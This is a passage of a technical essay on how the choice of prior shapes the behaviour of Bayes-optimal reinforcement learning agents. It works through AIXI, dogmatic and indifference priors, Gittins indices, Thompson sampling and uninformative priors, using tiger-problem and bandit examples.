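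Designers can also make a language model part of an explicitly Bayesian algorithm. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that applies Thompson sampling to whole episodes and explores efficiently in hard language tasks such as Wordle. But like any form of Thompson sampling, it would not listen in the tiger problem.

### What "any prior" requires in practice

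A trained network can reach the Bayes-optimal policy only if the designer can sample from the prior, the network can represent the necessary beliefs, and the optimiser finds the right weights. The claim by Vuorio and colleagues involves a prior over the reward for exploring. In the tiger problem that reward is a single number, so sampling is easy. Broader priors can be much harder to sample from. Fellows and colleagues point out that designers generally cannot specify the workings of every environment an agent might meet in the real world. One partial solution is to fit a posterior to logged data and draw the training environments from it.

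Even a prior that is easy to sample can contain environments that training misses. An environment with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100,000 training draws. If it causes a loss of a billion points, it lowers the exact expected return by 1,000 points and could determine the Bayes-optimal policy.

The network's design can also rule out the right policy. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the network's memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. But a network can also be too flexible. In the search-and-rescue task, Fellows and colleagues got the best results with a medium-sized model of outcomes. The largest allowed too many hypotheses for the agent to learn a good policy in the available optimisation steps. This suggests that a broad, uninformative prior could need more training than a narrow one, even though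 both have a Bayes-optimal policy.

The optimiser can fail even when the other two conditions hold, as it did with 50 machines and 500 pulls. A result for one prior therefore does not guarantee the same result for another.

An agent can instead plan while it is running. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) describes a method that draws possible environments from the agent's current beliefs, simulates many futures and picks the action that does best on average. This avoids meta-training a new network for every prior. But the agent needs an explicit posterior and a lot of computation at each step, and its policy is still only approximately Bayes-optimal.

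### Environments the prior never produced

If the prior gives an environment zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. An agent that is certain its hearing is 85 per cent reliable will never conclude that the true figure is 65 per cent. A network trained only with 85 per cent reliable hearing will make the same mistake. The growls it hears when reliability is 65 per cent could all have occurred in training, so it responds as it learned to.

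For observations that could never occur in training, such as growls from both sides at once, the training objective does not determine what the network should do. The network may still generalise well. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20-step runs kept working on 30-step runs. The toy problem with three symbols is weaker evidence of generalisation because, although its test symbol never appeared as a prompt in training, the hypotheses used for training already included the solution.

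Zintgraf and colleagues expect that in an environment outside VariBAD's training distribution, the encoder will update its beliefs incorrectly and the policy will not have learned how to act on beliefs that never arose in training. They suggest using large prediction errors as a warning sign and retraining the networks if necessary.

Standard meta-training gives an agent no incentive to be more cautious when its prior may be wrong. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a Bayes-optimal agent considers only expected return and acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the true odds. The paper also describes a modified training procedure that produced agents that respond to risk and to gaps in their own knowledge.

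Such caution can reduce returns when the original prior was reasonable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested this with a bandit in which a high-paying machine could cause a catastrophe. Bayesian agents whose prior badly underestimated the danger kept playing that machine and caused frequent catastrophes. A more cautious agent, which assigned no single probability to the danger and planned for the worst case, avoided much of this loss. In a relatively safe setting, however, its regret was substantially higher than the Bayesian agents'.

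## What optimality under a prior does not promise

Even if training gave an agent the exact Bayes-optimal policy for its prior, the agent would still have some regret, as it does in the tiger problem. It may never close the gap with the truly optimal policy, however long it runs, because whether it gathers the necessary evidence depends on its prior.

### Universal priors and AIXI

A *universal prior* gives positive weight to every environment that a computer could simulate, so it avoids ruling out the truth if the true environment is one of these. The usual version favours simple environments by halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that is Bayes-optimal under such a prior. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal general intelligence.

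The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for pure prediction. When a predictor with a universal prior guesses the bits of a computable sequence one by one, the length of the shortest program for the sequence limits how many errors the predictor makes. Switching machines changes that limit by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two.

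Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such protection, because an unlucky choice of machine is enough to produce their bad priors.

### A prior under which every policy is optimal

Their *indifference prior* is for an agent with a finite lifetime, which ignores all rewards after a fixed number of steps. A version of the tiger problem illustrates the idea. The agent acts by pressing one of three buttons, labelled "left", "right" and "listen". It believes that a random draw reassigns the buttons before every step, so that each button is equally likely to perform any of the three actions. Every policy then has the same expected return, about −45.5 without discounting, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, including one that presses "left" at once.

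The agent has not ruled out the truth, which is that the buttons always work as labelled. With a lifetime of ten steps, this is one of 59,049 equally likely sequences of reassignments. But the agent can't learn it from experience, because it believes the draws are independent. Even after the buttons have worked as labelled nine times, it expects the tenth press to be random.

Leike and Hutter's version scrambles the actions in all computable environments at once. Their machine reads a random string at the start of each program and uses it to decide which actions to swap. The string has to be as long as the agent's lifetime, so every program on this machine is even longer. Leike and Hutter consider such a machine unnatural. The theorem also no longer applies if the designer extends the agent's lifetime without changing the machine.

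### A prior under which one chosen policy is optimal

Under the *dogmatic prior*, any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. A version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows how it works. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is its discounted average reward.

1. Choose any computable policy, however foolish, and a small number such as 0.01.
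2. Give every environment a twin. The twin behaves identically while the agent follows the chosen policy, but pays nothing forever after the first departure.
3. Move 99 per cent of each environment's prior weight to its twin. The original keeps 1 per cent, so the prior is still universal.

Under this prior, departing from the policy has a 99 per cent chance of leading to zero reward forever and can earn at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 0.01. Following the policy is therefore the only optimal choice as long as the agent expects it to earn more than 0.01.

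The agent could tell an environment from its twin only by departing from the policy. While it follows the policy, both environments give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at 1 to 99.

Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3. That is well above 0.01, so the agent keeps following it, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem in this task, because later punishments don't matter to it.

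With a finite lifetime, this construction works for every deterministic policy. The agent has only finitely many possible histories, and the chosen policy has a positive expected reward after each one because a universal prior always leaves some chance of a reward. The designer can replace 0.01 with a number smaller than all these expected rewards, which makes the chosen policy the only optimal one for the agent's whole life. With an infinite lifetime, the result is slightly weaker. For any computable policy, some universal prior produces a Bayes-optimal agent whose return is as close as desired to that policy's return in every environment.

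The statement "this policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior" therefore excludes no behaviour. An agent that does absurd things for a thousand steps could still be Bayes-optimal for some prior. To be informative, the statement must name the prior, and it is reassuring only if there are good reasons to trust that prior.

Other notions of optimality don't solve the problem. Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments, because if a rival policy ever acts differently, some environment rewards the original action forever and punishes the rival's. They also considered a measure of intelligence that averages a policy's value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. An agent that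 is Bayes-optimal for one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from a different one.

### A flat prior and a single failure

Both of these priors are artificial, but an agent can also stop exploring too early under an ordinary, mild prior in a problem with no punishments.

An agent chooses between two slot machines, or *arms*, on every turn. The known arm always pays 0.6. The unknown arm pays 1 with some fixed probability, its success rate, and 0 otherwise. The agent's prior for the success rate is uniform between 0 and 1, and its discount factor is 0.9. Always playing the known arm is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

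The unknown arm is worth trying at first. Consider a simple plan: play it once, keep playing it after a success, and switch to the known arm after a failure. A success raises the expected success rate to 2/3, so the plan is worth

½ × (1 + 0.9 × (2/3)/0.1) + ½ × (0.9 × 6) = 6.2

Now suppose the first play fails. The expected success rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability that the unknown arm is better than the known one falls from 40 to 16 per cent. To see whether a second try is worthwhile, imagine that it would reveal the exact success rate, so that the agent could then choose the better arm for good. The expected payout of the better arm is 0.621, so the second try would be worth

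1/3 + 0.9 × 0.621/0.1 = 5.93

That upper bound is less than 6, and a real second try reveals less than the bound assumes, so the Bayes-optimal agent switches to the known arm. Edwards (2019) uses the same kind of bound to speed up calculations in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*.

After one failure, the agent switches permanently to the known arm. Playing that arm gives it no information about the unknown one, so its beliefs stay the same and it makes the same choice on every later turn.

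Published tables confirm the calculation. An arm's *Gittins index* is the fixed payment per turn at which the agent would be indifferent between that payment and the arm. The agent plays the unknown arm while its index is above 0.6. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives these values for a discount factor of 0.9:

| Results from the unknown arm | Expected success rate | Gittins index | Bayes-optimal choice |
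|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.703 | Unknown arm |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.500 | Known arm, for good |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.800 | Unknown arm |
| One success, one failure | 0.50 | 0.635 | Unknown arm |
| One success, two failures | 0.40 | 0.516 | Known arm, for good |

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) applies the same rule to the choice between avoiding an uncertain option and experimenting with it. The optimal decision-maker avoids the option whenever its index is below the sure payoff.

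Suppose the unknown arm's true success rate is 0.9. It fails on the first play in 10 per cent of runs, and the agent then never plays it again. In some other runs, the first play succeeds but early failures then lead the agent to abandon the arm, which raises the share of runs that end on the worse arm to about 11.5 per cent. In all these runs the agent loses an average of 0.3 per turn forever, and further experience never corrects the mistake.

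The policy is still good by the agent's own standard. With a true rate of 0.9, its discounted return averages about 8.7, compared with 9 for always playing the unknown arm. The permanent losses are rare, and discounting gives the distant ones very little weight. A designer who counts every turn equally would see a larger problem, since the average loss is about 35 points over 1,000 turns and keeps growing with more turns.

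A more patient agent explores for longer. At a discount factor of 0.99, the known arm is worth 60. After one failure, the agent could play the unknown arm up to three more times, return to the known arm at the first failure, and stay with the unknown arm if all three plays succeed. This plan is worth about 60.3, so a single failure no longer ends exploration, though a long enough run of failures still does. For two unknown arms, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) describes a result by Kelly (1981) that, under a technical condition on the prior, the index rule becomes playing the arm with the fewest failures so far as the discount factor approaches 1. An agent that follows this rule keeps returning to both arms, provided each sometimes fails.

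### The limits of choosing a better prior

A better prior would help in the two-armed example. But in the class of all computable environments, an agent with any prior will explore too little in some of them. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, and extended the result to any fixed prior.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a later version of the argument. An agent can collect a reward of 1/2 on every step or enter a corridor that gives no reward. The corridor is so long that entering it gives up nearly all the reward that counts in the agent's objective. A Bayes-optimal agent can enter only finitely many times, because it would learn from repeated visits that entering is almost worthless, while it assigns a good chance to getting 1/2 per step by staying out.

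A second environment is identical until after the agent's last visit to the corridor, but from then on the corridor leads to a reward of 1 on every step. The agent has no reason to look again, so it keeps collecting 1/2, and the optimal policy for this environment stays ahead by half the possible range forever. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. The second environment had positive weight in the prior, and the agent never saw evidence against it.

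### What the agent does learn

A Bayes-optimal agent learns about the consequences of its own actions. If its prior gives positive weight to the true environment, its estimate of the return from its current policy converges to the correct value with probability 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this for any policy.

The reason is that the agent forecasts by averaging over environments, including the true one. If the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, the agent gives any sequence of observations at least a millionth of its true probability. A million is about 2²⁰, so over the agent's whole life its forecasts can be at most about 20 bits worse than those of a forecaster who knew the true environment from the start. An agent that kept making substantial errors would eventually exceed this limit.

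The guarantee does not cover actions the agent never takes. In the example with two arms, the agent that gave up after one failure correctly predicts 0.6 on every turn, but its estimate for the unknown arm stays at 1/3, although the true value is 0.9. An agent with a dogmatic prior learns exactly how much its foolish policy earns, so checking either agent's predictions against its own records would not reveal the problem.

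The guarantee also assumes that the agent observes its rewards, which it does not in the set-up of Vuorio and colleagues.

### Adding exploration

One response is to make the agent explore more than the Bayes-optimal policy would. Under *BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, the agent explores for a long stretch when it expects to gain more information than a certain threshold. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy. The threshold gradually falls to zero, so exploration never stops permanently. If the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow too quickly, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero, whichever universal prior it started with.

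Thompson sampling has a similar guarantee. In the example with two arms, after one failure on the unknown arm, it has a 16 per cent chance of drawing a success rate above 0.6 for that arm. It therefore tries the arm again in about six turns on average, and eventually settles there if the true rate is 0.9.

Extra exploration can lose more reward than it gains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one good arm and many others, one of which is slightly better. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the good arm and loses 1 point over 100 turns compared with always playing the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one after another and loses about 50. Exploration can do far more harm where mistakes are permanent.

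An agent with added exploration is also no longer Bayes-optimal for its prior, so it loses the property originally claimed for any prior. The designer has overridden the prior because it might be wrong, which may be sensible.

### An initial teaching phase

The designer could instead force the agent to try many actions at the start, then let it follow the Bayes-optimal policy. If the unknown arm has a success rate of 0.9, five forced plays reduce the agent's chance of immediately abandoning it from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the rate is only 0.2, however, those plays lose about 1.6 points after discounting, compared with playing the known arm.

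*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that explores until some step and then follows the Bayes-optimal policy. The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps exploring until that policy is close to truly optimal. The agent can't tell when this happens, because it would need to know the true environment.

A teaching phase helps when the prior is mildly wrong about something the lessons test, but it cannot correct every prior. Suppose the phase lasts 1,000 steps, and the prior gives 99 per cent of its weight to environments that behave normally for those steps and then punish departures from a chosen policy. Nothing in the teaching phase is evidence against these environments, so the agent is as dogmatic at step 1,001 as it would have been without teaching.

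### A more natural reference machine

The dogmatic prior comes from a strange machine, on which worlds that punish disobedience have unusually short programs. Using an ordinary programming language instead may well avoid the worst cases in practice, since Leike and Hutter had to build their machines deliberately. But nobody has proved that it does, and a theorem would need to define which machines count as "natural".

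Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural machine. Müller imagined moving at random between machines, with moves more likely when one machine can simulate another using a short program. How often the process visited each machine in the long run could have measured how natural that machine is, but the process has no stable long-run distribution.

Another option is to accept only machines that can translate to and from a trusted reference machine with short programs. The designer then has to justify the choice of reference machine, and the test can still accept dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. In the other direction, the length of the translator depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the chosen policy, and "always do nothing" takes very few.

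An extra 7 bits add only about 7 to the limit on a predictor's errors, because the predictor sees the next observation whatever it guessed. But the same 7 bits can stop an agent from ever trying a different action.

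## What makes a prior uninformative

A designer who knows little about a problem wants a prior that adds as little as possible to the evidence. Statisticians have proposed several rules for finding one, but the rules often give different priors, and the choice among them can change what a Bayes-optimal agent does.

### Equal probabilities

The oldest rule, the *principle of indifference*, is to give all possibilities the same probability when no evidence favours any of them. For the two doors, this means a probability of one half each.

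*Maximum entropy* extends the rule to cases of partial knowledge. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how spread out it is. The designer treats the known facts as constraints and picks the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them. For a die with no constraints, each face gets 1/6. If the designer knows only that the die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probabilities rise steadily from about 5 per cent for a one to 35 per cent for a six.

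Both rules need a list of possibilities to spread the probability over. When the unknown is continuous, the resulting prior depends on how the designer describes it. Take the earlier choice between a slot machine that always pays 0.6 and one with an unknown success rate θ, at a discount factor of 0.9. One designer makes the prior flat in θ, while another describes the machine by θ², its chance of paying out twice in a row, and makes the prior flat in θ².

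| | Flat in θ | Flat in θ² |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that θ is below 1/2 | 50% | 25% |
| Expected success rate before any play | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expected success rate after one failure | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Bayes-optimal choice after one failure | Known machine, for good | Unknown machine |

Neither designer claimed to know anything about the machine, but a prior flat in θ² is the same as a prior flat in θ updated on one imaginary success. That success is enough to keep the second designer's agent exploring after a first failure. If the true success rate is 0.9, this agent gives up immediately only if the first two plays both fail, which happens in 1 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for the first designer's agent.

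### Jeffreys and reference priors

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same beliefs whichever parameter the designer uses. The *Jeffreys prior* has a density proportional to √*I*(θ), where *I*(θ) is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data change as θ changes. This works because √*I*(θ) rescales exactly as a probability density does when the designer switches to another parameter.

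For a machine that pays 1 or 0, *I*(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is largest when θ is near 0 or 1. The Jeffreys prior therefore puts about 20 per cent of its probability on success rates below 0.1 and another 20 per cent on rates above 0.9. A prior flat in θ puts 10 per cent on each of these ranges.

A *reference prior* is the prior under which the data are expected to add the most information. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, make this precise by imagining an experiment repeated *k* times. For each candidate prior, they calculate how far the posterior would move from the prior on average, and they choose the prior that maximises this movement as *k* grows without limit. In well-behaved models with one parameter, the result is the Jeffreys prior.

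When a parameter has no upper or lower limit, these rules often produce an *improper prior*, whose weights add up to infinity. The theorem that every prior has a Bayes-optimal policy does not cover improper priors, because it relies on averaging environments with weights that add up to one. Statisticians still use improper priors when the data lead to a proper posterior, but this can go wrong. Berger and colleagues give an example from Fraser, Monette and Ng.

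Someone picks a whole number θ and, with equal probability, reports half of it rounded down, double it, or double it plus one. If θ is 10, the report is 5, 20 or 21. A statistician who gives every whole number the same weight and hears "5" has three equally probable candidates, 2, 10 and 11, and so is two-thirds sure that θ is one of the larger two. But θ is one of the larger two only when the report is the halved number, which happens one time in three. Equal weights put too much of the prior on large numbers, and weights proportional to 1/θ correct the error.

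### Ignorance about which model holds

The flat prior on the slot machine's success rate expresses ignorance about that rate within a model that assumes the plays are independent and all have the same chance of success. These assumptions allow fast learning. After *s* successes in *n* plays, the expected success rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes in a row raise it from 1/2 to 11/12.

A more cautious designer might refuse to assume any model and give every possible sequence of results the same probability. Eleven successes in a row are then as probable as ten successes followed by a failure, so after ten successes the agent still gives another success a probability of 1/2. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this the uniform measure. It gives each sequence of length *t* a probability of 2⁻ᵗ and has the highest entropy of any distribution over those sequences.

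The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered this measure in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and rejected it because it makes learning from experience impossible. He preferred a measure that makes learning possible by applying the principle of indifference to the number of successes instead of to sequences. It gives each possible number of successes equal probability, then divides that probability equally among the sequences with that number. With three plays, the possible totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each gets 1/4. The one sequence with three successes gets the whole 1/4, and each of the three sequences with two successes gets 1/12. After two successes, a third has probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, the same as under a flat prior on the success rate.

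The uniform measure does more damage when an agent has to act. Suppose the prior is uniform over all mappings from histories to observations, and the reward is part of the observation. Every policy then has the same expected return:

1. Each such environment is a table with one entry for every possible history, including the action just taken. The entry is the observation that follows.
2. A uniform prior over tables makes the entries independent of one another, with each observation equally likely in each entry.
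3. The history gets longer at every step, so the agent never reaches the same entry twice. The entries it has already seen carry no information about the next one.
4. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward at each step is the plain average *r̄* over the possible observations. Every policy therefore has an expected return of *r̄*(1 + γ + γ² + …).

With three actions and two possible observations, the table for the first two steps has 21 entries, so there are 2,097,152 possible tables. The first observation rules out half of them. For any second action, the remaining tables split evenly between the two observations. Every policy is Bayes-optimal under this prior, as it is under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior.

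The *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning apply the same counting to prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible outputs for 0. Exactly one in nineteen maps 0 to 0, as most people would guess.

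*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that, with *n* possible labels and a uniform prior over functions, every algorithm has an expected error rate of (*n* − 1)/*n* on unseen cases, which is no better than guessing. Under such a prior, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even if it has been blue for a thousand years.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning a better prior from earlier problems only moves the difficulty to the choice of prior over sequences of problems. If that prior is uniform, the earlier problems provide no information about the next one. They compare this to evolution. If the first creatures were a uniform sample of all possible ways to respond to the world, those that survived three days of selection would do no better than chance on the fourth day.

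*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems' assumption seems absurd for any real situation, because real environments have structure. This is a reasonable argument for rejecting the uniform prior, but a designer who accepts it has chosen a prior based on a belief about the world.

### Universal priors

A universal prior favours structure without specifying which kind. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the standard version as roughly the probability that a universal machine prints a given sequence when given random bits as input. It is therefore also a kind of flat prior, but over the machine's inputs instead of its outputs. Suppose a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, and the shortest program that prints ten zeros and then ones takes 40 bits. Random input is about a million times more likely to begin with the first program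 than with the second, so after ten zeros the agent strongly expects another.

A universal prior depends on the choice of machine, much as a flat prior depends on the choice of parameter. Neth points out that on some machines, the shorter program is the one that switches from zeros to ones. Defenders reply that all universal priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. But no computer can calculate these priors exactly, and Neth shows that computable approximations do not always come to agree. Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to a universal prior for some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate one excludes very little.

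Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language, and propose favouring programs that are short for someone who already has all the information available at the start. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains extra information about the data. This gives a principled way to choose a prior, but the prior then includes the designer's existing knowledge.

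### Tigers and unreliable hearing

In the tiger problem, whether a flat prior helps the agent or leaves it learning nothing depends on a single fact about its hearing. Let *p* be the probability that a growl comes from the tiger's true side. Suppose *p* is 0.85 but the agent doesn't know this, and the designer gives it a uniform prior on *p* between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent has heard *L* growls from the left and *R* from the right. The probability of a particular sequence of this kind if the tiger is on the left is

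∫₀¹ *p*ᴸ(1 − *p*)ᴿ d*p*

If the tiger is on the right, *p* and 1 − *p* change places. The integral runs over the whole range from 0 to 1, so this swap doesn't change its value. The growls are therefore equally probable whichever door hides the tiger, and the agent's probability for each door stays at one half, whatever it hears.

After hearing a hundred growls from the left, the agent is almost certain that its hearing is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, but it can't tell which. Since listening never helps it choose a door, the Bayes-optimal policy is to open one at random, for an expected reward of −45.

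The Jeffreys prior for *p* doesn't help, because it is also symmetric about one half. A prior flat in *p*², the chance of two correct growls in a row, favours good hearing, so the agent can learn from growls. After *n* growls from the same side, the agent gives that side a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Whether the agent listens at all therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of parameter.

The designer could instead make the prior uniform between 0.5 and 1. This assumes only that hearing is better than chance. After *n* growls from the same side, the probability that the tiger is there is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

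| Growls, all from one side | Known accuracy of 0.85 | Flat from 0.5 to 1 | Flat in *p*² | Flat from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 93.8% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 91.7% | 50% |

Opening a door becomes worthwhile once the agent's confidence passes about 91 per cent. That takes two growls from the same side if the accuracy is known to be 0.85, three if the prior is flat from 0.5 to 1, and ten if the prior is flat in *p*².

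When the accuracy is unknown, the agent's confidence no longer depends only on how many more growls came from one side than the other. Under the prior from 0.5 to 1, three growls from the left and none from the right make the agent 94 per cent sure. Four from the left and one from the right give the same lead but make it only 89 per cent sure, because the conflicting growl makes poor hearing more likely.

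If an agent knows that its hearing is more accurate than chance, even a crude plan does better than opening a door at random. One such plan is to listen five times and then open the door opposite the side with more growls. Averaged over a prior on accuracy from 0.5 to 1, its expected return is about −12 without discounting, compared with −45 for a random choice. In the actual environment, where the accuracy is 0.85, the plan averages about 2, not far below the 5.2 an agent could get if it knew the accuracy.

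Vuorio and colleagues build this knowledge into the problem by assuming that the success rate of listening is always above 0.5. The assumption is weak and easy to overlook, but without it the growls would give the agent no information about where the tiger is.

### Priors that decide how fast regret grows

An uninformative prior can also do harm in a standard statistical model. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) studies slot machines whose payouts follow a bell curve with unknown mean μ and spread σ. Thompson sampling acts on draws from the posterior, so it also depends on the prior, although it is not the Bayes-optimal policy.

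For any reasonable policy, regret must eventually grow at least in proportion to log *T*, where *T* is the number of plays. Each inferior machine contributes at least

Δ log *T* / (½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²))

where Δ is the gap between its mean and the best one. With Δ and σ both equal to 1, this comes to roughly 20 points over a thousand plays and 40 over a million.

Honda and Takemura proved that Thompson sampling achieves this rate with a prior flat in μ and σ, or in μ and σ². With the reference prior, its regret can exceed the bound. With the Jeffreys prior, its regret grows at least as fast as some power of *T*, which is far worse than logarithmic growth in the long run.

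The damage comes from rare coincidences early in a run. Suppose the agent already knows that one machine has a mean of 0, and the other is better. By bad luck, the better machine's first three payouts are −1.01, −1.00 and −0.99. These results suggest a machine with a low mean and almost no spread. The agent will play it again only when it draws a mean above 0 from the posterior. The posterior formula in Honda and Takemura's paper gives these average waits:

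| Prior | Average plays before trying the better machine again | Increase in the wait if the three results were ten times closer together |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in μ and σ | 385 | 10 times |
| Reference | 60,000 | 100 times |
| Jeffreys | 8.7 million | 1,000 times |

A coincidence that is ten times tighter is about a hundred times rarer. Under the flat prior, the wait grows more slowly than the rarity, so the average effect of these coincidences stays limited. Under the Jeffreys prior, the wait grows faster than the rarity, so the rarest coincidences dominate the average loss. The reference prior is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

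Honda and Takemura add that the Jeffreys and reference priors are not necessarily bad, since they perform well except in these rare cases. A designer might accept them for their typical performance, but has reason to avoid them if average performance matters more.

Whether a flat prior performs well again depends on which parameters it is flat in. Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, show that a prior flat in μ and 1/σ fails to achieve the best rate, although one flat in μ and σ succeeds. They find the same pattern for machines whose payouts are uniform over an unknown interval. In that model, regret under the Jeffreys prior can grow at least as fast as √*T*. When *T* goes from ten thousand to a million, regret that grows as √*T* increases tenfold, while logarithmic regret increases by only half.

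Lee and colleagues also propose a fix that stops the estimated spread from becoming too small early in the run. In the example above, their rule for bell-curve payouts would cut the wait under the Jeffreys prior from 8.7 million plays to about 35. With this change, Thompson sampling achieves the best rate under both the Jeffreys and reference priors. But as they note, the agent no longer samples from a true posterior, so the method is not strictly Bayesian.

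The choice of prior matters less in simpler models. For machines that pay 1 or 0, Thompson sampling achieves the best rate with either a flat prior or the Jeffreys prior. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) covers another simple model, in which payouts depend linearly on unknown parameters and the noise has a known size. On average over the prior, a wider prior mainly adds a loss from early exploration that doesn't grow with the number of plays. Machines with bell-curve payouts are harder because the agent also has to learn the spread, and a mistake about the spread can make it overconfident about the mean.

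### Whether any prior expresses ignorance

*Subjective Bayesians*, following Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, treat a prior as a person's degrees of belief. On this view, rationality requires beliefs to be consistent and to change by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't determine which prior to start with. Sterkenburg describes the prior as an assumption that suits some circumstances and not others, with no absolute justification. The tiger example supports this view, because a flat prior over accuracy makes reversed hearing as probable as good hearing, which is a substantive and odd belief.

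Objective Bayesians want a standard prior that doesn't depend on who is doing the analysis. Berger defends the word "objective" for priors that appropriately reflect a lack of subjective information. *Reference Analysis* claims less, presenting reference priors as agreed standards for scientific communication and denying that they describe anyone's personal beliefs. Kass and Wasserman (1996) report in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that Jeffreys first treated such priors as unique representations of ignorance but later came to see them as conventions.

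A convention is useful only if people can agree on it. Sweeting (2011), in *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, observes that there are many possible criteria, some of which depend on the choice of parameter, and that even a single criterion may not give a unique answer. José Bernardo, who introduced reference priors, told Irony and Singpurwalla that people who use such priors are too often unaware of exactly what they imply.

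The two camps disagree less when data are plentiful. Kass and Wasserman concluded that Jeffreys's rules remain reasonable in large samples, but when samples are small relative to the number of parameters, "it is dangerous to put faith in any default solution". Nearly twenty years later, Wasserman wrote in *Lost Causes in Statistics II* that the number of parameters is now often very large, and called noninformative priors a lost cause.

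That verdict is too strong for a slot machine with one unknown success rate, where a few dozen plays outweigh any of the standard priors if the agent makes them. It fits better where the agent's own choices determine how much data it gets, because the prior can keep it from gathering data. The rules don't help when no data can arrive, as with the reward for listening in the set-up of Vuorio and colleagues. The Fisher information about that reward is zero, so the Jeffreys rule gives no prior. The expected movement from prior to posterior is also zero for every candidate prior, so the reference rule cannot choose between them.

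## When a flat prior still gives good behaviour

An agent with a flat prior over the two doors listens and finds the gold in 99.5 per cent of runs. If it also has a flat prior over its hearing accuracy, from 0 to 1, it opens a door at random. Whether a flat prior leads to good behaviour depends on five conditions in the problem it is used for.

### The five conditions

1. The prior gives the truth positive weight. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. For a continuous unknown such as a success rate, every exact value has probability zero, so the condition is that every small interval around the true value has positive probability. A flat prior meets it inside its range but not outside. With a prior flat from 0.5 to 0.8, an agent whose true accuracy is 0.85 would settle just below 0.8.

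2. The data can tell the hypotheses apart. Under a flat prior over hearing accuracy from 0 to 1, no number of growls can show whether the agent's hearing is good or reversed, so it never learns where the tiger is.

3. The agent's own actions produce those data. A few more plays would correct the agent that gives up on a slot machine after one failure, but it never makes them.

4. The agent can recover from early mistakes. Opening the wrong door reveals where the tiger is, but in the single-door game this comes too late to be useful. A trap, which no later action can undo, violates this condition completely.

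5. There is enough time, or enough earlier data. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. The site's prior then determines most of what the visitor sees.

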